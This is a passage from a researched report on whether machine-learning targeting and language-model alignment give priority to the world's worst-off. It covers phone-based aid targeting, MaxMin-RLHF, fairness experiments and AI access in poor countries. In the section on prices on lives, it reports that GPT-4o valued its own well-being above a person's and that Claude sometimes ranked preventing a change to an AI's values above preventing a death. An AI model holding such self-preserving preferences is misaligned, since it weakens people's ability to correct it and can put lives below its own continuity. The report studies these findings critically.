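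Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude poor women by mistake than poor men. They also found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions or ages, although accuracy varied slightly. Geographic targeting produced the largest departures from parity. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that accuracy also differed between the country's regions.

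This is good evidence that the model did not introduce a large new bias against women with phones. But the check could include only households whose phone numbers matched the companies' records, so it could not detect the exclusion of women who had no access to a phone. A worst-group rule that compared men and women among phone users would also miss these women. If the designers had compared people with phones to people without them, they would have found an exclusion rate of 100% in the second group, which training on phone records could not have reduced. Reducing it would have required another way to enrol and pay people, such as visits by local officials.

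The team also estimated how much good each method would do with a $4 million budget, assuming that money is worth more to people who consume less. Dividing the budget equally among all 154,238 registrants would have given each about $26. Larger payments to a well-chosen share of them would have done more good, and phone targeting would have done the most good in the rural programme. The team describes these gains as utilitarian. A prioritarian formula would strengthen the case for finding the poorest people and for including those without phones.

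### What the money did

A later randomised trial tested whether the payments improved people's lives. The trial covered 49,083 people whom the programme had judged eligible, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. Starting in November 2020, 27,673 of them received five monthly payments of about $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 later received the same total as a lump sum they had not been told to expect.

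Surveys in May 2021 found that the payments had improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. These gains are small, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The researchers detected no larger gains for women than for men, although women received about 15% more money. The trial shows that cash helped the people the model selected. Because it did not test other ways of choosing recipients, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from machine learning.

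The researchers also tried to measure the gains from phone records alone, which would have been much cheaper than a survey. A model trained on data from before the payments found no meaningful effect, and newer data only partly reproduced the survey results. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, think this is probably because phone records don't reliably show short-term changes in well-being among people who are all fairly poor. A government that relied on these records might have concluded that the programme had failed.

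Phone targeting has also had mixed results elsewhere. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) tested it on an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. *Poverty Mapping* reports that, given one ultra-poor household and one other, the phone model would identify the poorer one 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a measure based on possessions and 71% for one based on consumption. Predictions also go out of date. In Togo, using a model or phone records about 18 months old reduced precision, the share of selected people who were truly among the poorest, by 10% to 14%. That would cancel most of the advantage over geographic targeting.

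### Why accuracy is not enough

A more accurate model can leave a group no better off, or harm it. If a bank learns to predict defaults among poor applicants more accurately, it may lend to more of those who can repay, or it may refuse more people. Both results would count as progress under a worst-group rule applied to the model's errors.

The benefit of a decision can also vary from person to person. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug. Patients lose no healthy life if it works without side effects, but they lose the equivalent of 0.8 years if it causes serious ones. Untreated patients lose 0.4 years, so the drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Suppose patients from a minority have a lower chance on average, so the hospital treats fewer of them. To equalise treatment rates, it might have to treat minority patients whose chance is only 30%,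 who would expect to lose 0.56 years with the drug and 0.4 without it. Under a maximin rule based on years of healthy life, these patients would not get the drug, whereas under demographic parity each extra treatment would count as a gain.

Sometimes the model predicts the wrong thing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a widely used American system that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but used the cost of their health care as a proxy for how ill they were. It favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. Better predictions of Black patients' costs would not have solved this, because the hospitals needed to know how ill people were.

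## Can language models be made to give priority to the worst-off, and do they now?

The designers of a loan or aid system choose what it maximises. Developers of a language model base much of its target on people's opinions of its answers. Priority for the worst-off would therefore have to come from how developers collect and combine those opinions, or from principles they write for the model to follow.

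### How feedback training averages people

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe it in three steps.

1. Developers train a general language model on good examples of the task.
2. People compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is about *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).
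3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model in step 1. The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

Step 2 averages people's preferences, because a single reward model has to fit everybody's choices. Suppose a hundred people compare two answers to a question about a child's fever. The first says to see a doctor tomorrow, and the second explains what to do at home and which signs mean danger. The eighty people who live near a clinic choose the first answer, and the twenty who live a day's walk from one choose the second. The reward model fits this split best by scoring the first answer 1.39 points higher, because *e*^1.39 is about 4, which gives that answer 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, of being chosen.

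Step 3 can then make the model give the majority's answer almost every time. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the majority's answer 80% of the time when β is 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. When β is 0.25, the odds rise to 256 to 1 (4⁴), and the answer that suits people far from a clinic appears less than 0.5% of the time. Averaging does the most harm when the question doesn't reveal who is asking. A user who mentions the distance might still get the answer that suits them, since the reward model can learn that such questions need a different answer.

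The usual defence of adding up users' preferences is utilitarian, but the result may not be good even by utilitarian standards. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases that defence on Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under the theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences about risky prospects meet standard conditions of rationality, everyone counts equally, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. But a comparison between two answers records only which one a person prefers, not how much the difference matters to them.

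Suppose the first answer about the fever is worth 10 to each person near a clinic and nothing to the others, while the second is worth 9 to each person near a clinic and 10 to each of the others. The second is better on average, at 9.2 against 8, but the first wins the vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes RLHF as building a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. It measures the resulting loss, called distortion, by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average that training produces. If the model always gives the first answer, the distortion is 9.2/8, or 1.15. A prioritarian would usually consider the loss worse than this, because the people who bear it are probably poorer.

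A developer could reduce such losses by giving some people's feedback more weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that under RLHF, the welfare effects of giving each source of feedback slightly more weight cancel out only on average. The weighting is optimal only if the effect is zero for each source. Otherwise, developers could raise total welfare by giving more weight to some sources and less to others.

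With more than two possible answers, the majority can lose too. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), standard reward learning behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns points for each rival that a voter ranks below it, so an answer that most people rank second can beat one that a majority ranks first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes how even the best-fitting reward can score answer B above answer A when every rater prefers A, if the reward has to be a linear function of an answer's features.

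*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when developers pool judgments from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model does not follow society's preferences. A fairer way of combining those judgments would still leave out anyone the developers did not ask.

### Maximin for groups of raters

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must serve some groups badly when preferences differ enough. A group does worse under the shared model than under one trained for it alone, by at least an amount proportional to *ε*(1 − *η*), where *η* is the group's share of the population and *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are. This minimum loss is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, applies maximin to groups of raters.

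1. Choose the number of groups, and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own raters. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Estimate the average reward that each group would give the language model's current answers, and find the lowest.
5. Adjust the language model slightly to raise that group's reward, again with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
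6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

The method finds the groups from patterns in people's choices, so nobody has to label them beforehand, which is an advantage over the worst-group training used for classifiers.

The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

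A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. In the first pair, as the ratio of the larger group to the smaller rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy in predicting the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The first number in each cell is for the larger group (or the first group, where the two are equal), and the second is for the other.

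| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

With a 10:1 ratio, ordinary RLHF left the smaller group with a model slightly worse than one with no feedback training, so it failed even a no-harm test. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair. But the raters used to build its reward models seem to have been evenly divided between the two groups, and much of its improvement over the 10:1 model may have come from that. The middle column is therefore a fairer comparison, and there MaxMin-RLHF's advantage is only 1 to 8 percentage points, in a test of just 50 prompts.

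MaxMin-RLHF also needs a convention for comparing one group's scores with another's, much as the prioritarian formulas need a zero point for well-being. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, because the formula in step 2 of RLHF uses only differences between scores, but it can change which group has the lowest average.

### Other welfare functions

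Researchers have since developed methods that need less computation and other ways to combine groups' preferences. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes MaxMin-RLHF's training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation. It proposes mixing the preferences in a later processing step instead. *Projection Optimization* (2025) covers several ways of combining objectives and groups, and notes that most earlier work used a weighted sum. An earlier method by Zhong and colleagues could use other formulas, but developers had to retrain the model whenever they changed the formula.

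Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward for each party and tried three welfare functions. The utilitarian function adds the parties' rewards, the Nash function multiplies them, and the egalitarian function takes only the lowest. Computer scientists often use "egalitarian" for what philosophers call maximin. Suppose three versions of a model would satisfy two groups to the following degrees.

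| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 | 20 |
| Version Y | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2,400 | 40 |
| Version Z | 45 | 45 | 90 | 2,025 | 45 |

The utilitarian function selects X, the Nash function selects Y and the egalitarian function selects Z. The Nash function multiplies people's satisfaction scores, which ranks options in the same way as adding the logarithms of those scores. It is therefore the prioritarian sum with γ = 1, applied to satisfaction with answers instead of well-being. Developers who find maximin too extreme already have a prioritarian alternative.

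Two papers from October 2026 address other weaknesses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* compares each group's welfare with the best that any feasible policy could achieve for that group. This makes more sense than comparing raw scores, but a group that no policy can help much would look well served. *Who Should We Listen to More?* addresses an earlier step, choosing whom to ask for feedback. It divides a limited feedback budget among types of user, or "personas", using a welfare function that depends on how well the feedback represents each type. A developer could use this approach to spend more on users whose preferences are hard to predict. Like the alternatives to ordinary RLHF in general, it is still mostly a research topic. In March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* described some of the work on MaxMin-RLHF and related methods as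 preprints rather than settled practice.

### Badly served is not badly off

As with classifiers, the people a language model serves worst may not be the worst-off. Imagine that retired surgeons find a model's medical answers too simple and give it 40 out of 100, while hospital cleaners give it 70. Farmers who live on $2 a day have never used it. A maximin rule would require more technical answers to raise the surgeons' score. The cleaners might then understand less, and the farmers would be left out because they gave no score.

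A prioritarian would maximise the sum of *g*(*wᵢ* + *bᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is a person's well-being without the model and *bᵢ* is what the model adds to it. Raters' comparisons of answers don't measure either quantity. Two people can prefer the same answer equally consistently even if it saves one of them an hour and saves the life of the other's child. To use the formula, developers would have to find out how raters live and what happens after they read an answer. They would also need estimates for people who never rate anything.

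Asking poorer people for feedback would help, but people who have adapted to hardship may be satisfied with low-quality answers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that involving communities in alignment has distributive risks, because the quality of the result depends on whether a community has the institutions to discuss and communicate its values. The poorest places often lack such institutions.

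Common research practices make the problem easy to overlook. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. It also describes a shift from human raters to synthetic data and to models that judge other models. MaxMin-RLHF's main experiment is an example, since GPT-4 played every rater. A language model could play a farmer in Malawi too, but its choices would be guesses based on what other people have written about such farmers.

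### Writing the priority down

Developers can write principles that cover people who give no feedback. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace some of the human comparisons in RLHF. A developer could add a principle such as "when people's interests conflict, give extra weight to those who are worse off", which would apply to the farmers even if none of them had ever used the model.

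The wording would matter a great deal. An instruction to be fair might require only that a model treat all users alike, and an instruction to benefit humanity is compatible with maximising total well-being and leaving the poorest where they are. To find out whether Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec gives priority to the worst-off, a reader would therefore need to look for a rule on how much others may lose so that the worse off can gain. Even a clear rule would cover only what the model does. The company still decides the price, the languages it invests in and the phones the service will run on, and these decisions probably matter more to whether very poor people benefit.

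It also matters who writes the principles. Li describes a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues, who asked historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI should follow and found differences between their answers and developers' own rules. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that emphasising particular principles might leave marginalised groups underrepresented. People in extreme poverty elsewhere have even less influence than the groups in the US study, who at least live in the country where several leading developers are based.

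A model must then apply the principle correctly. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) told four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) that they cared about a particular idea of fairness, then asked them to divide goods. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed instructions to care about the worst-off person, or about avoiding envy, in a significant share of answers, but in fewer than half. When told to minimise inequality, GPT-4o succeeded about 17% of the time and the other models mostly failed. Some errors were simple, such as comparing two numbers wrongly. Current models calculate far better, so they would probably follow a clear rule much more often.

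### Dividing goods between people

Hosseini and Khanna also tested the same four models by simply asking for the fairest division. They used ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007, and put each problem to each model 100 times. They added an example of their own, in which two people want three goods that cannot be split. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

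| Division | First person | Second person | Total | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third goods to the first person, second good to the second | 80 | 40 | 120 | Highest total |
| First good to the first person, the rest to the second | 45 | 65 | 110 | Maximin |
| Third good to the first person, first good to the second, second good thrown away | 35 | 35 | 70 | Equality |

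When the models had to work out a division themselves, they rarely chose an equal one. In one of the ten problems, 32.6% of people proposed the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models more often chose efficient divisions, in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, or envy-free ones, in which nobody would rather have another person's share. They tended to make the worst-off person as well off as possible when the division also avoided envy, but chose to avoid envy when the two aims conflicted.

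In another problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If the first person gets the first good, the second person the second and the third person the third, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving all the money to the second person then brings everyone to 45, which satisfies both equality and maximin and wastes nothing. A majority of human respondents (55.1%) found this solution, while it appeared in 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the other two models'.

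GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved very differently when they could choose from a menu of solutions instead of writing their own. GPT-4o selected the equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never selected it. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude had produced unequal divisions partly because they could not find equal ones. When the models wrote their own solutions, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality.

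But choosing equality is different from giving priority to the worst-off. In nine of the ten original problems, all but the money problem described above, the equal division was inefficient. In the two-person example, equality leaves both people worse off than maximin does. A model that prefers equality in such cases is levelling down. Many of the human participants did the same, so training models to imitate them would not produce prioritarian models.

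### AI agents behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by repeating Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment with AI agents. They told the agents to behave like college students. They followed much the same procedure as the original experiment, except that the agents took turns to speak and earned only symbolic money.

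The main version used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers then tried Chinese models (DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM) and other American ones (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and two versions of xAI's Grok). The table shows how many groups chose each principle.

| Principle | People | Gemini | Chinese models | Other US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
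| Highest average with a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with limited inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The most popular choice everywhere was to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. But 14 of the 33 groups of Chinese models chose to maximize the minimum income, the researchers' version of Rawls's difference principle. Only one human group did so. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a group of agents gives the poorest absolute priority or just a guaranteed minimum. We can't conclude that country of origin caused the difference, because the models also differ in size and training.

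The Gemini agents' choices also varied with the language they used. In English, 30 of 34 groups chose a floor, compared with 27 in Mandarin and only 17 in Spanish, where another 15 failed to agree on anything. It would be a serious defect in a welfare system if the priority given to poor applicants changed with the language of the instructions, even though a person's view of justice may also depend somewhat on language.

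Even the stable part of the result is hard to interpret. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment is famous, and the models probably learned about it in training. They were also playing the role of students, so the floor may be what they predict students would choose. Deck and colleagues caution that behaviour in such experiments may not carry over to real applications, where an agent may not be given a list of principles.

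### Prices on lives

Asking a model which principle it favours might not reveal how it weighs particular people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this indirectly. They showed models many pairs of outcomes, each in both orders, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They then used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome.

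To compare lives, the researchers varied both the country and the number of people, and fitted the formula *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They found that GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, although they note that it may deny any such preference if asked outright. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later blog post by Arctotherium that used a similar method, includes a summary of GPT-4o's full ranking. Nigerians were at the top, followed by Pakistanis and Indians, while Germans, Britons and Americans were at the bottom. One Nigerian life was worth roughly 20 American ones.

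The ranking compares nationalities rather than levels of well-being, so a Nigerian millionaire would count for far more than a homeless American. It therefore doesn't amount to priority for the worst-off, even though it runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, which concern for poor people does not explain. They consider the exchange rates a morally concerning bias.

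The size of the rates is also misleading. With this formula, saving ten people instead of one adds 2.3*a* to utility. If *a* is small, because a model's choices hardly respond to the number of people, even a slight preference for one nationality produces an enormous exchange rate. A rate of 10 to 1 may then mainly show that the model is insensitive to the number of people. The wording of the question adds to the doubt, because asking which state of the world is preferable is a little like asking which of two pieces of news is better. A model might answer differently if it had to decide whom to save.

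In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results depend on the task. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to compare 50 outcomes, some of which involved saving a life in one of seven world regions. The models made these choices both when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

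The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. The order of outcomes involving human lives was among the least stable. Qwen3-30B's rankings of these outcomes had a correlation of only 0.42 between two of the tasks, though Claude's correlations were 0.96 or higher. Yet when Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

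Models also value people's time differently depending on where they live. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much compensation people in different countries should get for waiting, and compared the answers with what national income would predict. All five set relatively low amounts for many countries in Asia and South America. The highest amounts relative to income were in Oceania, where on average 64.5% of countries were above the prediction, while results for Africa were more balanced. Priority for the poor would not produce this pattern. Lower compensation for a poor person could be reasonable, since a smaller sum does them as much good. But a government would be mistaken to use these amounts to decide whose queues to shorten, because it would then treat an hour as less important wherever the model had set low compensation.

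None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, and newer models may be more consistent. Still, results differ between tasks, so a test in one setting is weak evidence about another. An agency that wants a model to help choose aid recipients would have to test it on that task, in the languages its staff use, with pairs of applicants who differ only in how badly off they are.

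## Do the world's poorest people benefit from AI today?

Very few of the world's poorest people use AI, but people can benefit from it without using it themselves, for instance when a nurse uses it to read a scan or a government uses it to forecast floods. It is much harder to count how many people benefit from AI than how many use it.

### Who is online and who uses AI

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026 and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries, 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries (ITU 2026). Worldwide, 79% of men and 74% of women are online. The gap is larger between towns (82%) and the countryside (63%), where most very poor people live.

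Most people who don't use the internet live within range of a mobile network. About 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, so people without coverage make up at most an eighth of those who are offline. Price is one obstacle for the rest. In the countries that the UN classes as least developed, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, three times the usual target for affordability. Someone there who earns half the average would spend 12.2% of their income on the same plan. Many people also lack a phone. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind.

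AI use is even more unequal than internet use. The World Bank reports that by April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Because only about a third of people in low-income countries are online, roughly one person in 450 there had adopted it. Adoption has probably grown since, but the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) still put low-income countries' share of all ChatGPT use below 1% in April 2026.

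Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product in a given period. In the table, the 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
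|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft and the press describe this as a widening gap, and it is widening in percentage points. But use has grown by about a quarter in both regions, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. An egalitarian who measures inequality by differences would say that AI use is becoming more unequal, while one who uses ratios would see little change. A prioritarian would ask who the new users in the South are and how much AI has helped them, but we can't tell either from these figures.

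The estimates are also least certain where people are poorest. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymised data about the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. Where few people own a computer, the estimate depends heavily on these adjustments.

Anthropic compares each country's use of its model Claude with the use that the size of that country's working-age population would predict. In September 2025, it found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as predicted, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that use has since become slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use rising from 45% to 48%.

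Anthropic (2026) says that GDP per capita explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. The blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that claim, along with a newspaper headline that presented Anthropic as warning that rich countries' greater use could deepen inequality. Caution about the headline is reasonable, because a correlation between income and use cannot show that AI is making rich countries richer.

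Even heavy use in a poorer country may not involve poor people. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India ranks second in the world in total Claude use but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Four states account for more than half of India's use, and 45.2% of the tasks relate to software jobs. The per-person figure averages over programmers in Bengaluru and landless labourers in Bihar, though probably only the programmers use Claude. These figures describe countries rather than households, so at best they give an upper limit on how many very poor people use AI.

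### Does AI work as well for poor users?

For people who can get online, language is a smaller obstacle to using AI than it was two years ago. *L'IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage*, an article on the Tunisian technology site THD, describes models' results on MMMLU, a test with the same knowledge questions in fourteen languages other than English. The average gap between scores in those languages and in English has fallen from about 10 points in 2024 to less than 1. The fourteen languages include Bengali, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, which many very poor people speak.

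That is real progress, but the test covers written questions in widely spoken languages. It doesn't measure how well a model understands a farmer speaking Chichewa over a bad phone line.

The same answer can also cost more in some languages. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge developers for each one. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov and colleagues (2023) compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Speakers of those languages would have paid more, waited longer and reached the model's limit on text length sooner. Newer models use fewer tokens for many of these languages, so the worst differences have shrunk.

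A model may also give a worse answer because of what it has been told about the user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The questions were preceded by short invented biographies of the user, which varied in education, command of English and country. The models were less accurate when the user had little education or weak English, and least accurate when both were true. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

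These models date from 2023 and 2024, and few people describe their background before asking a question. But many assistants now store what users have told them, so a similar flaw in a current model could affect people who don't mention their schooling in their question. Developers could easily repeat the experiment with each new model.

An AI tool can also give answers that would be correct elsewhere but are wrong for the place where it is used. The World Bank describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries. Another tool, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images. A general knowledge test would not detect either problem. Both problems matter more for poor patients, who may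 be unable to pay for an unnecessary test or a second trip to the clinic.

### What trials have found

Controlled trials provide better evidence of benefit than usage figures. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori sends lessons and questions by text message and works on basic phones with weak networks. Henkel and colleagues (2024) studied it with about a thousand pupils in eleven schools. Pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. The study estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. The World Bank puts the gain at nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 per pupil.

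In Nigeria, secondary-school students used Microsoft's Copilot to practise English after school for six weeks. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English, and 0.31 on a wider test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gains were largest for girls and for students who were already doing well.

In both studies, the pupils who used AI also spent more time on the subject than the comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice. That matters less if the practical alternative to an AI tutor is no extra lessons than if the same money could pay for a human tutor or a simpler program.

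The best-known medical study took place at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. A tool built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compares visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, covering 39,849 visits in total. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. The study therefore does not establish that the tool made patients better off, though a real benefit could be hard to detect because most people who visit a clinic recover anyway.

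Another Kenyan trial, randomised and run across 40 health facilities, tested PROMPTS, a chatbot that answers questions from mothers. The World Bank reports that mothers with access learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. Such a service could save lives where women recognise danger signs too late, but seeking care helps only if the clinic can treat them.

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana changed their plans after receiving forecasts from an AI weather system. Some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, and others made net savings of up to $560, which is a lot of money for a smallholder. The extra spending is a benefit only if the harvest repays it.

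In a trial run by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised Kenyan small-business owners on matters such as stock and marketing. According to the World Bank, only businesses that were already performing well benefited. Otis and colleagues found that weaker businesses did worse with the assistant than without it. The owners of stronger businesses seem to have been better at choosing which advice to follow. Combined with the Nigerian result, this suggests that some AI tools help most those who are already ahead, even within a fairly poor group, and that a developer who looked only at the average would miss this.

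These trials took place in poor countries, but none selected people for being extremely poor, and few participants were likely to be among the world's worst-off. The Nigerian students had reached senior secondary school, which many of the poorest children never do. The patients in Nairobi lived in a capital city, and the mothers had already made contact with a health facility. The farmers were probably the worst-off of these groups, but a farmer who can respond to a forecast by planting more has land and some money.

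It is hard to know how much of the benefit would carry over. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. Among the region's ten-year-olds, 89% cannot read and understand a simple text, so someone would have to teach them to read before they could use a tutor that works by text message. But the potential benefit is larger where there is no doctor or trained teacher. A mediocre AI medical assistant might greatly help a patient in a village without a clinic, even if it did little for one in Nairobi.

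The World Bank says that definitive evidence of AI improving growth, jobs or public services at scale is "hard to find". In health care, for example, it finds that only 0.2% of articles on AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Miners, data workers and call centres

The AI industry also affects people who work for it or compete with it. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. Some said the work had traumatised them. At the lowest rate, they took home about $10.50 for an eight-hour day, which is very little for such work but would keep most small households above the extreme poverty line. These workers have a serious complaint about how the company treated them, whether or not they are among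 the worst-off.

Miners are more likely to be among the world's poorest people. Small-scale miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo often dig by hand, in dangerous conditions, for minerals that end up in electronics. Sahebi and Formosa treat mining for AI as part of a longer history of rich countries obtaining resources and labour cheaply. They cite an estimate by Jason Hickel and colleagues that this drained $242 trillion from low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2015. But that estimate covers the whole world economy and ends before the current AI boom. Phones, cars and other goods use the same minerals, and nobody seems to know how much of the harm to miners is due to AI, or how many families would lose their income if demand fell.

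Call-centre workers risk losing their jobs to chatbots. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that employment in call centres worldwide was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but this does not prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The industry is still growing in some places. The Philippine trade association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

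Other evidence on outsourcing is also mixed. According to the World Bank, one large online freelancing platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. But some studies find no measurable effect of AI on outsourcing, and others suggest AI could increase it.

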